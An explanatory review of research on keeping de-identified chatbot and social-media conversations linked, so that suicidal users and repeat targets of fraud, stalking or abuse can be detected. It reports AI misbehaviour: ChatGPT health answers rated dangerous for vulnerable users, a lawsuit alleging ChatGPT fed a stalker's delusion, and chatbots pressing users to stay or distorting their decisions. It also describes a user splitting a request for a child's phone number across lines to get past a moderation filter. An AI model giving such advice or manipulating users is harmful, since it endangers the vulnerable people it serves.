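The closest experiment to removing linkage used Twitter data. In *A Time-Aware Transformer Based Model for Suicide Ideation Detection on Social Media*, Sawhney, Joshi and colleagues (2020) set out to recognise suicidal intent in 34,306 tweets, of which 3,984 were suicidal. They removed names, email addresses and web links but kept each user's tweets together under an anonymous code. They then trained versions of one model that were given different amounts of the user's past tweets, up to the 100 most recent.

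| What the model saw | Suicidal tweets found | Average F1 for suicidal and other tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The current tweet only | 55.1% | 0.731 |
| Plus earlier tweets in random order | 60.8% | 0.730 |
| Plus earlier tweets in the right order | 79.5% | 0.778 |
| Plus the time between tweets | 81.0% | 0.799 |

History in random order gave only about a fifth of the total gain in recall and did not improve the F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms. Most of the benefit came from chronological order, which suggests that a company that keeps user codes but scrambles or coarsens the dates could lose much of the codes' value.

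However, the jump from 55% to 81% probably overstates the value of history. The test set included 647 users with no earlier tweets, and the full model still found 74% of the suicidal tweets in that group from the current tweet alone. The version trained on single tweets may have flagged tweets less readily. Its F1 score, a fairer measure of the difference, was only 0.068 lower than the full model's. Two psychology students had labeled individual tweets rather than users' histories, so the history helped a 2020 model match human judgments of single tweets. A more capable model might need less history to do this.

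Human readers also change their judgments when they see more context. In *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset*, Li and Zhao (2025) had two people rate 500 recent posts from a Reddit forum about suicide on a four-level scale. The raters judged each post on its own, then again after reading two earlier posts by the same user and other people's comments on those earlier posts. The rating rose for 171 posts (34%) and never fell.

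A user's rating is unlikely to fall on this scale, because any mention of a past attempt puts them at the top level no matter how long ago it happened. The 34% is therefore best read as the share of cases in which the user's past contained something more serious than the latest post. Unlinking would hide that past, but the figure doesn't show that a third of these people were in more danger at the time of their latest post than it suggested.

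In an earlier competition, giving teams more of each user's posts did not raise the best score. Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019), in *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*, asked teams to sort Reddit users into four levels of suicide risk. In the data, tags replaced names and each user had a number. The best official score was 0.481 out of 1 when teams had only a user's posts from the suicide forum. It was 0.457 when they could also use the user's other Reddit posts, more than 130 on average. One team that entered both rounds scored 0.459 in the first and 0.457 in the second.

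The extra posts had little chance to help, because the people who assigned the risk levels had read only the posts from the suicide forum. If a user had revealed a past attempt elsewhere, the assigned risk level would not reflect it. The forum posts were also already linked, so the comparison was between a short history and a long one. In a third round, teams had only users' everyday posts, with the suicide forum and other mental-health forums removed. The best overall score was only 0.268, but the same system scored 0.527 at picking out people at severe risk, so ordinary conversations can carry some of the signal.

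Knowing the order of a user's posts doesn't always help identify risk. In *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021), a model that pooled all of a user's posts had a 21% higher F1 score for people who had attempted suicide than one that followed the posts through time. This was because the risk level in these users' posts hardly varied. A detector that flags only decline would miss someone who has been in a bad state throughout.

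These studies support keeping conversations linked, but their figures can't be applied to chatbots, because they all use datasets of public posts in which suicidal users are far more common than among chatbot users. The benefit of linking seems largest when the latest message is ambiguous and smallest when the user is already writing in a forum about suicide. Chatbot users write about everything from recipes to tax, so ambiguous messages should be common. Social media moderators already have to judge suicidal posts without access to the user's timeline, according to Sawhney, Joshi and colleagues (2021) in *Towards Emotion- and Time-Aware Classification of Tweets to Assist Human Moderation*.

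### The same answers, with and without the user's past

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) provides the best evidence from real chats. It uses the donated ChatGPT histories from *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. Before the upload, a script on each donor's computer stripped names but left the conversations linked. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health.

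Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of ChatGPT's answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The context-blind rating used the answer and up to five preceding exchanges from the same conversation. Each conversation received the score of its least safe answer and counted as high-risk if that score was 3 or below. By this measure, 20.6% to 26.3% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country.

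For the context-aware rating, a smaller model first read the user's earlier conversations and wrote a profile of lasting facts relevant to health, such as chronic illnesses, mental state, family situation and finances. The profile left out names and included nothing from later conversations. The judge then rated the same answers again with access to the profile. The comparison covers the 5,657 conversations, from 427 users, that had a usable history.

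| Country | Conversations | High-risk without the profile | High-risk with it | Low-risk ratings that became high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% | 25.2% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% | 26.0% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% | 26.1% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% | 26.3% |
| All | 5,657 | 29.3% | 44.9% | 25.8% |

About one in four conversations that looked safe in isolation looked unsafe once the judge knew who was asking. The reverse was rarer, with 5.6% to 9.9% of the conversations first rated high-risk becoming low-risk. These percentages have different bases, so the counts are easier to compare. Across the four countries, roughly 1,030 conversations moved into the high-risk group and 150 moved out.

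One user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT how to respond to messages from a former partner. ChatGPT speculated about what the former partner was thinking, expressed sympathy and suggested professional help, and the judge scored the conversation at 6. The user's profile recorded severe suicidal thoughts and a habit of self-punishing rumination. Given the profile, the judge scored the conversation at 1, because the speculation fed the user's insecurities.

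In Brazil, the score for a conversation about getting closer to a relative fell from 7 to 1 because the user had earlier described childhood abuse by that relative. The profile contained no names, so the judge must have recognised the relative from the family relationship.

The high-risk share rose most in conversations about fitness and lifestyle, by 26 to 30 percentage points. Exercise advice that suits most people can injure someone recovering from surgery. Conversations about emotional wellbeing had the next largest rise, at 14 to 24 points. In India they became the topic with the largest high-risk share, at 61.7%.

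### How close this comes to a test of lost linkage

The comparison isolates the effect of linkage fairly well. In both ratings, the judge saw identical answers and the recent part of the current conversation, without names. The main difference was the information from the user's earlier conversations, which disappears when a company deletes the code that links them.

But the prompts also differed slightly. The context-aware prompt required the judge to analyse the user's vulnerabilities first and allowed it to lower the overall score by a point for a highly vulnerable user. To check whether this explained the result, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared three component scores that both prompts defined the same way. In all four countries, the judge rated harm as more likely and more severe, and the answer's safeguards as weaker, when it had the profile.

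This shows that the judge was consistent, but a judge that has just listed someone's vulnerabilities may overestimate the risk in any conversation. The share of changed ratings was almost the same in four quite different countries, which could reflect a real regularity or a habit of the judge. Giving the judge another user's profile and counting how many ratings still fell would be a good test. After adjustment for the original score, the odds of becoming high-risk were 3.5 times as high for conversations about emotional wellbeing as for general health questions, which counts against a mere habit.

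No clinician checked the changed ratings. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk without seeing the profile, and found a concrete fault in each. That supports those ratings but not the ones that changed later.

The sample is also unusual, so the one-in-four figure shouldn't be applied to chatbot users in general. The participants were paid online workers who agreed to share their histories, and the 5,657 conversations were riskier than average before anyone added a profile. In India, the context-blind rating put 29.3% of them in the high-risk group, compared with 21.5% of all health conversations. In Brazil, 107 people supplied 2,772 of the conversations, an average of 26 each.

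The study's most important limitation for crisis detection is that it rates answers rather than users. An answer can be dangerous for a user who is not in crisis, as with the exercise advice, and a user in crisis can receive a safe answer. The profile was also poorly suited to tracking a crisis. It kept lasting traits and discarded one-off events and plans, so it could have dropped a single question about means of self-harm. It also merged facts from different dates into one list, which hides any decline. A detector with the full dated history would have more evidence, so the study may understate how much linking conversations helps to find people in crisis.

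Linking each user's conversations also showed how risk varied with age. Age had little to do with risk until profiles were included, but conversations from users aged 36 and over were then 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk group as those from users aged 18 to 25, probably because older users had disclosed more illnesses and medicines. Linked histories also let the researchers compare models on the same people. Among the 240 users who took health questions to both GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.1, the share of conversations with a high-risk answer was 19.0% for the older model and 27.8% for the newer one. Without linkage, a change in who was using each model could explain such a difference.

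### Why users don't supply the missing history

Unlinking conversations would lose little information if people repeated the relevant facts every time they asked for advice. Kempermann and colleagues, whose rating scale Roy Chowdhury and Garimella borrowed, tested something close to this by adding up to five facts about the user to the question. Without those facts, the context-aware rating for highly vulnerable users was 3 and the context-blind rating was 5. With them, the context-aware rating rose to almost 4, still about one point below the context-blind rating.

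The reason doesn't seem to be that people mention the wrong things. The team asked 100 regular chatbot users per topic which facts they would be most likely to include, and asked professionals which mattered most for safety. On health topics, the two groups' top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average. But each full profile had 14 entries, and for someone with debts, a chronic illness and nobody to help, the danger can come from the combination.

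People may disclose less in practice than they say they would in a survey. The study also used single questions and did not test chatbots that remember earlier conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors behaved more as people normally do, because they were using ChatGPT for their own purposes. Many of them had revealed the important fact in an earlier conversation and did not repeat it.

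### Three weak signs from one person

A calculation shows how much linking a user's conversations can add when each sign of crisis is weak. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is in crisis, and that a sign such as a question about not being able to sleep appears in 40% of conversations with users in crisis and 5% of conversations with everyone else. The sign is eight times as common among users in crisis, so each time it appears, it multiplies the odds that the user is in crisis by 8.

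The odds start at 1 to 999. After one conversation with the sign they are 8 to 999, which is a probability of 8/(8 + 999), or 0.8%. If three linked conversations all contain the sign, then

odds = (1/999) × 8 × 8 × 8 = 512/999

probability = 512/(512 + 999) ≈ 34%.

Without the link, the three conversations could come from three different people, each with a 0.8% chance of being in crisis. A study limited to single transcripts, such as Anthropic's, can't combine conversations to improve on that estimate.

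The difference determines whether anyone can act on the sign. Among a million users with three conversations each, the first conversation alone would flag 400 people in crisis and 49,950 others, far too many to review. The sign would appear in all three conversations for 64 people in crisis and 125 others, and a small team could read those 189 histories. But requiring the sign all three times would miss the other 936 people in crisis, so it raises precision but greatly reduces recall. A better detector would combine several kinds of evidence and would not require the same sign each time.

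The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent within each group. Among users in crisis, a sign in one conversation must not make the same sign more likely in the next, and the same must hold for everyone else. But someone with chronic insomnia will ask about sleep repeatedly without being in crisis, just as the crime novelist keeps setting off alarms.

Suppose that once the sign has appeared, the chance of seeing it again in each later conversation rises to 60% for users in crisis and 20% for others. The second and third conversations then multiply the odds of crisis by only 3 each (60/20), so all three conversations together multiply the odds by 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 instead of 512.

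| Linked conversations with the sign | Chance of a crisis if signs are independent | Chance if signs tend to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 34% | 6.7% |

If the later conversations were copies of the first, for instance because the user pasted the same question again, the chance would stay at 0.8% no matter how many there were.

Nobody has published how strongly signs of crisis repeat across a chatbot user's conversations, but a related measurement suggests that the effect could be large. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 conversations from the DelusionEval collection for risky chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to have emotions or pressing the user to stay. When one reply showed a behaviour, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely to show it as an average reply was. In the insomnia example, the sign becomes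 four times as common among users who are not in crisis. But the paper's figures are for chatbot replies within a single conversation, where repetition is more natural than between conversations weeks apart.

Linked evidence can also be stronger than the multiplication implies, because the signals may not be independent. Many people ask about sleep, and many ask how to get a photo taken down. If users who are not in crisis seldom ask about both within three weeks, the two questions together are stronger evidence of crisis than each considered separately. An analyst could learn whether this is true of Maya's questions only from a dataset that also links other people's conversations.

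Long histories create a different problem, because signs are more likely to accumulate by chance. Suppose a sign appears in 5% of conversations with users who are not in crisis. Even if each appearance is independent, 46% of these users would show the sign at least three times in 50 conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors had an average of 162 conversations each. A rule that flags anyone with three signs anywhere in their history would therefore flag many heavy users who are not in crisis. If the detector looks only at a two-week period in which a user has five conversations, the chance of at least three accidental signs falls to about 0.1%.

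A useful detector needs data showing which conversations came from the same user and how far apart they were. A pseudonym and dates that preserve these gaps provide this without the user's name.

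## Repeat targets: when the name itself is the warning sign

A pseudonym lets an analyst link one user's conversations even after software has removed every name. For example, somebody may ask in spring about an online suitor who needs money for a visa, and in summer about a firm that offers to recover what the suitor took. An analyst who sees both conversations together can recognise a repeat target of fraud.

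The pseudonym doesn't help when the person in danger is someone other users write about. A stalker may ask about a former partner from several accounts, or five pupils may each ask a chatbot for jokes about the same classmate. The target may never have used the chatbot and so may have no pseudonym. Often only her name connects the conversations, and names are the first thing de-identification removes.

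Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write clinical-looking reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She also alleges that his chat logs named specific people he was targeting.

A target's name matters most for detection when no single account reveals the plan. In one case where a single account did, a 25-year-old Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend and described where she spent her time. OpenAI reviewed the chats and reported him to the FBI, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a Korean news report (박, 2026). Those chats would have been just as alarming with [PERSON] in place of her name.

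### How well one episode predicts the next

Fraud victims are more likely than other people to become victims again. Correia's *Patterns of online repeat victimisation and implications for crime prevention* cites the Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which 8.48% of respondents had experienced fraud or computer misuse, such as hacking, in the year to September 2019. These victims had an average of 1.21 incidents each.

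That average is higher than chance would produce. If everyone faced the same expected number of incidents, λ, and incidents struck independently, then

share of people hit at least once = 1 − e^(−λ)

average incidents per victim = λ / (1 − e^(−λ)).

If incidents struck people at random, a victim share of 8.48% would imply a rate of λ = 0.0886 incidents per person and an average of 1.045 per victim. Victims actually averaged 1.21, which is nearly five times as many incidents beyond the first as expected by chance (0.21 against 0.045). The gap is wider for violence, where victims averaged 1.55 incidents against an expected 1.01.

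Criminologists have two explanations for why some people are victimized repeatedly. The first crime may reveal a risk that already existed, or it may raise the risk, for instance because a fraudster has learned that this person pays. In either case, a detector can use the earlier crime as evidence of risk.

Correia also studied 10,001 reports that individuals in three Welsh police areas made over two years. Linking the reports required personal details, so Correia had to do it on police premises before anonymising the data. About 4% of victims made 8% of the reports. Half of the repeat reports came within 12 days of the previous one, and most concerned the same type of crime.

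The 4% is probably too low. Victims report only about 8% of frauds to the police, according to the survey's estimates, and the police often record several payments to one fraudster as a single crime. The fraudsters' own records avoid both problems. In *Using Scammers’ Data to Estimate the Impact and Importance of Preventing Repeat Mail Fraud*, Langton, Deliema and colleagues (2024) analysed the files of four American mail-scam operations that ran for almost 20 years and found that 62% of victims had responded more than once and 8.8% more than 20 times. The 62% and the 4% aren't directly comparable, because people had many more chances to pay again during two decades of mass mailings than during the two years of police reports.

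Age was a fairly weak predictor of who would pay again. *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2023) used data from the same kind of records and found that victims in their 70s and 80s had a 9% higher risk of another episode than victims in their 50s, after accounting for the number of earlier episodes. Keeping age bands but removing the links between each person's episodes would have discarded the more useful information.

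The evidence on domestic abuse is more mixed. *Differentiating risk* (Weir, 2024) found that 34% of 46,871 victims in a large English police force's records had reported more than one incident in about three years. In a smaller group that Weir analysed in detail, the share was 53% for people abused by an ex-partner and 39% for people abused by a current partner. But *Targeting Escalation in Reported Domestic Abuse*, by Bland and Ariel, counted pairs of victim and offender in 36,000 Suffolk records and found that 76% of the pairs had no repeat call.

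One report is therefore a weak sign that another will follow, but several are a strong sign. In separate research, Bland found that the chance of a further call rose with each call and passed 50% after the third. However, over half of the pairs with the most serious harm in that research had no earlier contact with the police about domestic abuse. A detector of repeat targets that relied on police records would have had no earlier reports to use in those cases.

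Identifying repeat targets can help protect them from further fraud. DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), in *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization Among Older Victims*, ran a randomised trial in which American postal inspectors wrote to people who had paid a mail scam. Over four months, one letter cut repeat victimisation by 8.6%, and the letter plus five further mailings cut it by 22.4%. The researchers needed the victims' addresses to send the letters and to recognise new payments in the post.

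### Four conversations about one woman

Suppose four ChatGPT accounts each send a message about Dana Whitlock, an invented receptionist at a dental practice. One version of the stripped log replaces every name with a tag, and the other uses a consistent surrogate, "Carol Finch".

| Account | Names replaced with a tag | Names replaced with a consistent surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Which gyms near the station open at six? [PERSON] trains before work. | Which gyms near the station open at six? Carol Finch trains before work. |
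| B | Write a one-star review of a receptionist called [PERSON]. | Write a one-star review of a receptionist called Carol Finch. |
| C | Which street can you see from [PERSON]'s balcony in this photo? | Which street can you see from Carol Finch's balcony in this photo? |
| D | When do dentists close on Fridays? I want to surprise [PERSON]. | When do dentists close on Fridays? I want to surprise Carol Finch. |

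With tags, these four conversations seem to come from a gym-goer's friend, an unhappy patient, somebody curious about a photo and somebody planning a treat. Linking each user's own conversations wouldn't help, because each account wrote only once. With the surrogate, a reader can see that all four are about the same woman, without learning Dana's real name. The accounts ask when she exercises, where she lives and when she leaves work, and one attacks her reputation. They could belong to one person or four.

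This works only if a name gets the same surrogate across the whole log. The numbering scheme in *Seeing Is Not Knowing* is consistent only within one participant's archive, so it wouldn't show that a girl in another archive was also writing about Tess Moran.

Consistent surrogates can also connect several victims of one offender. Bland found that 17% of domestic abuse offenders had more than one victim. If three women each name the same man when asking a chatbot whether their boyfriend's behaviour is normal, a consistent surrogate would preserve the connection that tags would hide.

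### Who speaks to whom

Research on grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them, relies heavily on knowing who said what. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) reports that detectors usually classify an author, a segment of chat or an entire conversation. An author-level detector pools everything one person wrote, so it can't work without speaker labels. Most detectors also analyze conversations only after they end. The paper instead labels the strategy behind each message, so that a detector can flag grooming while it is still happening.

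In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026) show how pseudonyms can preserve these labels. They collected about two million messages from 105,214 players of four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. A script gave every player a code such as "user_00001" and reused it wherever that player appeared.

In one exchange, a player asks another what school year they are in, and the second player gives a year and says they are young. The first player then asks for "a #", the filter blocks one of their messages, and they type "numbe" and "r" on separate lines. Each line is harmless by itself, but a reader who knows that one person wrote them all sees someone trying to get a child's phone number past the filter. Up to 48 players can share a server in these games, so a log without speaker labels would mix those fragments with everyone else's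 messages.

The codes also let Kaushik and colleagues count blocked messages per player, and a small group of players accounted for most of them. But the researchers didn't test how much worse a detector performs without the codes, so the study illustrates the value of linkage without measuring it. It also concerns people talking to each other, whereas in a chatbot transcript the other speaker is a machine, and the groomer appears only in what the child says about him.

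None of these studies looked for repeat targets in chatbot transcripts. No such test appears to have been published, either for users who return with new episodes or for people named in other users' chats. We therefore don't know what share of these targets a detector would find, or how much redaction would reduce that share.

### Where consistent surrogates fail

Some data includes an identifier that is always written the same way, so researchers can find repeat victims without names. *Tracking Counterfeit Cryptocurrency End-to-end* (2020) followed victims of fake digital coins by their wallet addresses, the long codes used to send and receive payments. Over 29% had fallen for the scam more than once, and one had paid the same scam address 19 times.

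People in chats have no such code, so software has to decide from the wording which mentions refer to the same person. Even the police find this difficult with official forms. *Improving Police Data Collection to Measure Repeat Demand* (Phoenix, 2023) examined 325 domestic abuse files on 68 victims at one English force, and found that different spellings and punctuation of names stopped the force from recognising repeat cases. Phoenix recommends giving each person a unique number. That would help the police more than it would help a chatbot company, because an officer can ask for a date of birth before assigning the number, while the company has only what the user typed.

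Software can allow for misspellings by merging names that look alike. Kaushik and colleagues merged usernames that were more than 90% similar. To compare messages, they used the formula

similarity = 2M / (length of first text + length of second text),

where M is the number of matching characters. Applied to names, it gives "Dana Whitlock" and the misspelling "Dana Whitlok" a similarity of 2 × 12 / 25, or 0.96. But "Dan Whitlock", who might be her brother, also scores 0.96. The nickname "Dee" scores about 0.13, and "my ex" or "that cow on reception" would need a reader who understood the whole conversation. A 90% threshold would therefore confuse Dana with Dan and miss Dee.

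Common names cause the opposite problem, because they link conversations about different people. Suppose a chatbot's users have a million slightly worrying conversations a month about private individuals. A name that belongs to one in 100,000 of the people mentioned would turn up about ten times by chance, so four mentions would not be evidence of a repeat target.

Rarer names are better evidence, but there are a great many of them. If a name belongs to one in 10 million of the people mentioned, the expected number of chance mentions is 0.1, and the probability of at least four is

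1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1²/2 + 0.1³/6) ≈ 0.0000038.

If all 10 million names were that rare, about 38 would still reach four mentions by coincidence each month. A small team could read those conversations and rule out most of the names using details such as the person's town or job, unless de-identification had removed these too.

Matching across companies is harder still. If the man behind accounts A to D used a different chatbot for each message, every company would hold one harmless-looking conversation, with its own surrogate for Dana's name. DeLiema and Langton (2021) matched victims across four fraud organisations in *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams*, but they had names, postal addresses and a file of address changes. Chatbot companies would have to exchange real names or agree on a shared code, and users seldom type the full address of the person they're writing about. Victims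 of domestic abuse also move to escape their abusers, as Phoenix notes, so addresses can become unreliable for matching the people who most need it.

### The case against tracking people who never agreed

Unlike a user, Dana hasn't accepted the chatbot company's terms, and she may not know that the company holds anything about her. Replacing her name with a surrogate doesn't remove this objection, because the surrogate is still personal data about her under European law if somebody uses it to follow what happens to her.

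Kaushik and colleagues faced a similar problem, because they recorded players without asking them. They argued that people behave differently when they know they are being studied, and that earlier researchers who asked for consent in chatrooms got few acceptances or were banned. They also argued that contacting 105,214 players afterwards could re-identify some of them. An ethics board approved the study after a full review, and the team kept the raw recordings on a drive with no network connection.

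This defence suits a study of public game servers that publishes only overall findings and a few disguised excerpts. It is much weaker for a company that keeps a permanent record of people named in private chats. But part of it still applies, because to ask Dana for consent, the company would have to find her and tell her that strangers are writing about her, even though the pattern might be a coincidence of names.

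A list of repeat targets would also be dangerous if it leaked. Fraudsters already keep records of past victims to exploit them again, as Federal Retirees' *Defrauded and re-frauded* (2025) warns. One of their methods is the "recovery scam", in which they charge people for help getting back lost money. A table of the women chatbot users ask about most often, with a key to their real names, would be just as useful to a stalker with a friend at the company.

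The record could be unfair as well as dangerous, because it would consist of what other people said. In the lawsuit against OpenAI, the reports allegedly portrayed the woman as the abuser. A system that gathered every mention of her would gather those claims too, and she could not easily correct a file she didn't know about. The system could also mistake an abuser for a victim. If a violent man's former partners all asked a chatbot for advice, he would appear in several accounts, and a simple count of mentions would make him look like the target of a campaign.

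A chatbot company may be the only party able to see the pattern before somebody gets hurt, which is a serious argument for tracking. But it assumes a detector that works, and nobody has shown that one does. For now, there is a good case for replacing each real name with a consistent surrogate within a single account's history, which preserves the pattern in the user's own messages. Matching named people across all accounts by default seems hard to justify.

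Kaushik and colleagues suggest that Roblox reserve closer monitoring for players whose messages the filter has blocked many times. A chatbot company could likewise compare surrogates only among accounts whose users had already threatened or harassed somebody. The comparison would include far fewer people, but it would leave out Dana, because none of the four messages about her contains a threat.

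## Counting vulnerable users in grouped data

A company can use a count to measure how common situations like Maya's and Dana's are, and can publish that count without releasing any conversations. The usual method is to group similar conversations, hide any group that is too small, and report the size of the others. This gives users a good deal of protection, but the hidden groups are often the ones that matter most to someone studying vulnerable users.

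### How Clio sorts conversations

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which the company uses to study conversations with its chatbot, Claude, without anyone having to read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026).

Clio starts with a question an analyst has written, such as what the user asked for. A small language model reads each conversation and answers the question in at most two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out phone numbers, email addresses and all proper nouns, including names and places. For Maya's message, it might write: "The user sought support after a classmate posted photos again. They reported not sleeping and feeling that nobody would notice their absence." The instructions don't forbid mentioning her age or her foster home, but a two-sentence answer has little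 room for either unless the analyst asked about them.

Software then converts each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and groups the answers with a method called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, which can be in the thousands. K-means picks a centre for each group, assigns every answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Because every answer must be put in a group, an unusual conversation ends up in whichever common group is closest. Maya's could be grouped with complaints about bullying or questions about insomnia.

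Clio next drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum prevents one person who returns 60 times from forming a group alone.

A larger model names and describes each remaining group. It sees 50 answers chosen at random from the group, plus 50 from just outside it for contrast. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which has to fit most of the answers. If children wrote 4% of a group's conversations, about two of the 50 answers would come from those conversations, and a model that followed its instructions would not mention children in the name.

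Finally, another model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any group whose description reveals private information. A score of 1 means the text could identify one person or a small group. A score of 3, which is acceptable, means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people.

Analysts can also ask questions with fixed answers, such as whether a user seems to be in a crisis. The system tallies these answers, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). A tally can count much rarer patterns than an open question can reveal, because patterns found through open questions must be common enough to form a group. But someone has to think of the pattern before it can be tallied, while an open question can reveal one that nobody expected.

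### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful or unethical subjects, such as dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures, it got 84% right. The researchers think overlap between these topics and Claude's reluctance to deal with them explain part of the drop.

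On average, each topic in the first set made up 5% of the conversations, so the test doesn't show how accurately Clio would group a topic that appears in one conversation in 300. Small error rates matter much more for rare topics. If Clio wrongly put 1% of ordinary conversations into a crisis group, and one conversation in 300 was a real crisis, about three-quarters of the group would be mistakes.

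For privacy, the team scored 5,000 real conversations at successive stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. But 5,000 conversations don't make many groups. At 100 conversations each, the size the paper assumes when it estimates costs, there would be only 50, and finding no leak in 50 groups is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the sample as 25,000, which would lower that limit to about 1%.)

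Outside tests have had mixed results. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the groups Anthropic released in 2026, and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats and found that Clio's layered safeguards, including the final audit, can fail.

Even when every layer works, Clio is, according to Tamkin and colleagues, "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". It also can't prove that something isn't happening. An analyst who sees no group about children in crisis can't tell whether there were no such children, too few to meet the minimum for a group, or many whose conversations were scattered among groups about homework and sleep.

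### Safety runs without the safeguards

Tamkin and colleagues report that when Anthropic used Clio to find people misusing Claude, it did not apply the minimum group sizes or the final audit, and it could link the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff could see these results.

The company's stated reason was that it needed to identify accounts that broke its rules and act against them. In one case, Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together and removed them.

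The system's designers used four layers of privacy protection to describe users as a group. When they needed to find some of those users, they left out two of the layers and restored the link to users' accounts.

But the paper's examples all concern misuse, and a user in crisis hasn't broken any rule. The same system could in principle find such a user. Anthropic rates how concerning a conversation is from 1 to 5, and its example for level 4, "Likely needs review", is a conversation involving potential self-harm. The paper doesn't describe a safety run that led anyone to a user who needed help.

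Anthropic's published policy still allows authorised staff to trace some results to individual accounts. Its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, describes "a different version of Clio" for safety work that permits this. The page is undated, uses the system's old name, and doesn't state whether that version still runs without minimum sizes or an audit. Anthropic's 2026 description of its research programme neither repeats nor withdraws the policy. It adds that when a research run finds violations, the company passes the grouped results to its Safeguards team.

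Grouped data can also help vulnerable users indirectly, by revealing errors in detectors that work on individuals. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unconstrained roleplay with sensitive themes, and had wrongly flagged many requests for advice on CVs. The same comparison could show that a crisis detector misses teenagers who write "sewer slide", without anyone needing to know which teenagers they were.

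### One conversation in 300

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They were mainly looking for "disempowerment", which they define as a chatbot distorting a user's beliefs, making value judgments for them, or taking over decisions that they would later regret. Because vulnerable users may be easier to influence, the team also rated each user's vulnerability as none, mild, moderate or severe.

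A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. It found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or imminent danger to the user's safety, in about one conversation in 300. Moderate vulnerability appeared in about one in 55, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

Sharma and colleagues sorted the 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability into 562 groups. The most common problems were isolation, relationship crises and mental health. Most of these users seemed to have some support from other people, but with gaps. Most conversations contained no explicit sign of self-harm, though a notable number included passive suicidal thoughts, and a smaller set involved abuse, threats or the loss of housing. Users who were more vulnerable were also more likely to have a conversation with the potential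 to disempower them. The researchers obtained this level of detail from summaries that contained no names.

Each description covers an average of 56 conversations, so it can make the problems of many users look like those of one person. One description lists bereavement, medical emergencies, trauma, legal proceedings, financial collapse and unstable housing, but the user faced three or more major stressors at once in only 15 to 20 of the conversations it covers.

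They may also exaggerate. Anthropic warns in its appendix that Claude will report problems that aren't there if a question forces it to name one in every conversation, and that the instructions for naming groups slightly bias it towards names that clearly describe harm. Sharma and colleagues avoided the first problem by including "none" on their scale, but they noticed during development that some descriptions didn't perfectly match the underlying transcripts. Such errors are hard to catch because the system is designed so that nobody reads the conversations.

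### How classification errors change the count

The rate of one in 300 also depends on how accurately the model rated each conversation. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that measure accepts a moderate case rated as severe. Moderate cases were about six times as common as severe ones. If the model had rated 5% of them one level too high, they would make up more than a quarter of the severe total. Some severe cases were probably missed too, since the screening model kept only about 90% of the relevant conversations.

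Counting has an advantage over finding individuals here, because an analyst who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and true rate p,

measured rate = r*p + f*(1 − p)

p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

Suppose the measured rate is one in 300 and recall is 90%. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the true rate is about one in 385. If it is 0.3%, the true rate is about one in 2,700. The correction works without anyone knowing which conversations the model got wrong, but for a rare condition it needs a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. To tell 0.1% from 0.3% with any confidence, people would have to check thousands of ordinary conversations by hand.

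### Why the rate doesn't count people

Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether two worrying conversations came from the same person, because "privacy restrictions limit us to analyzing single chat transcripts". A rate of one conversation in 300 therefore can't be read as one user in 300.

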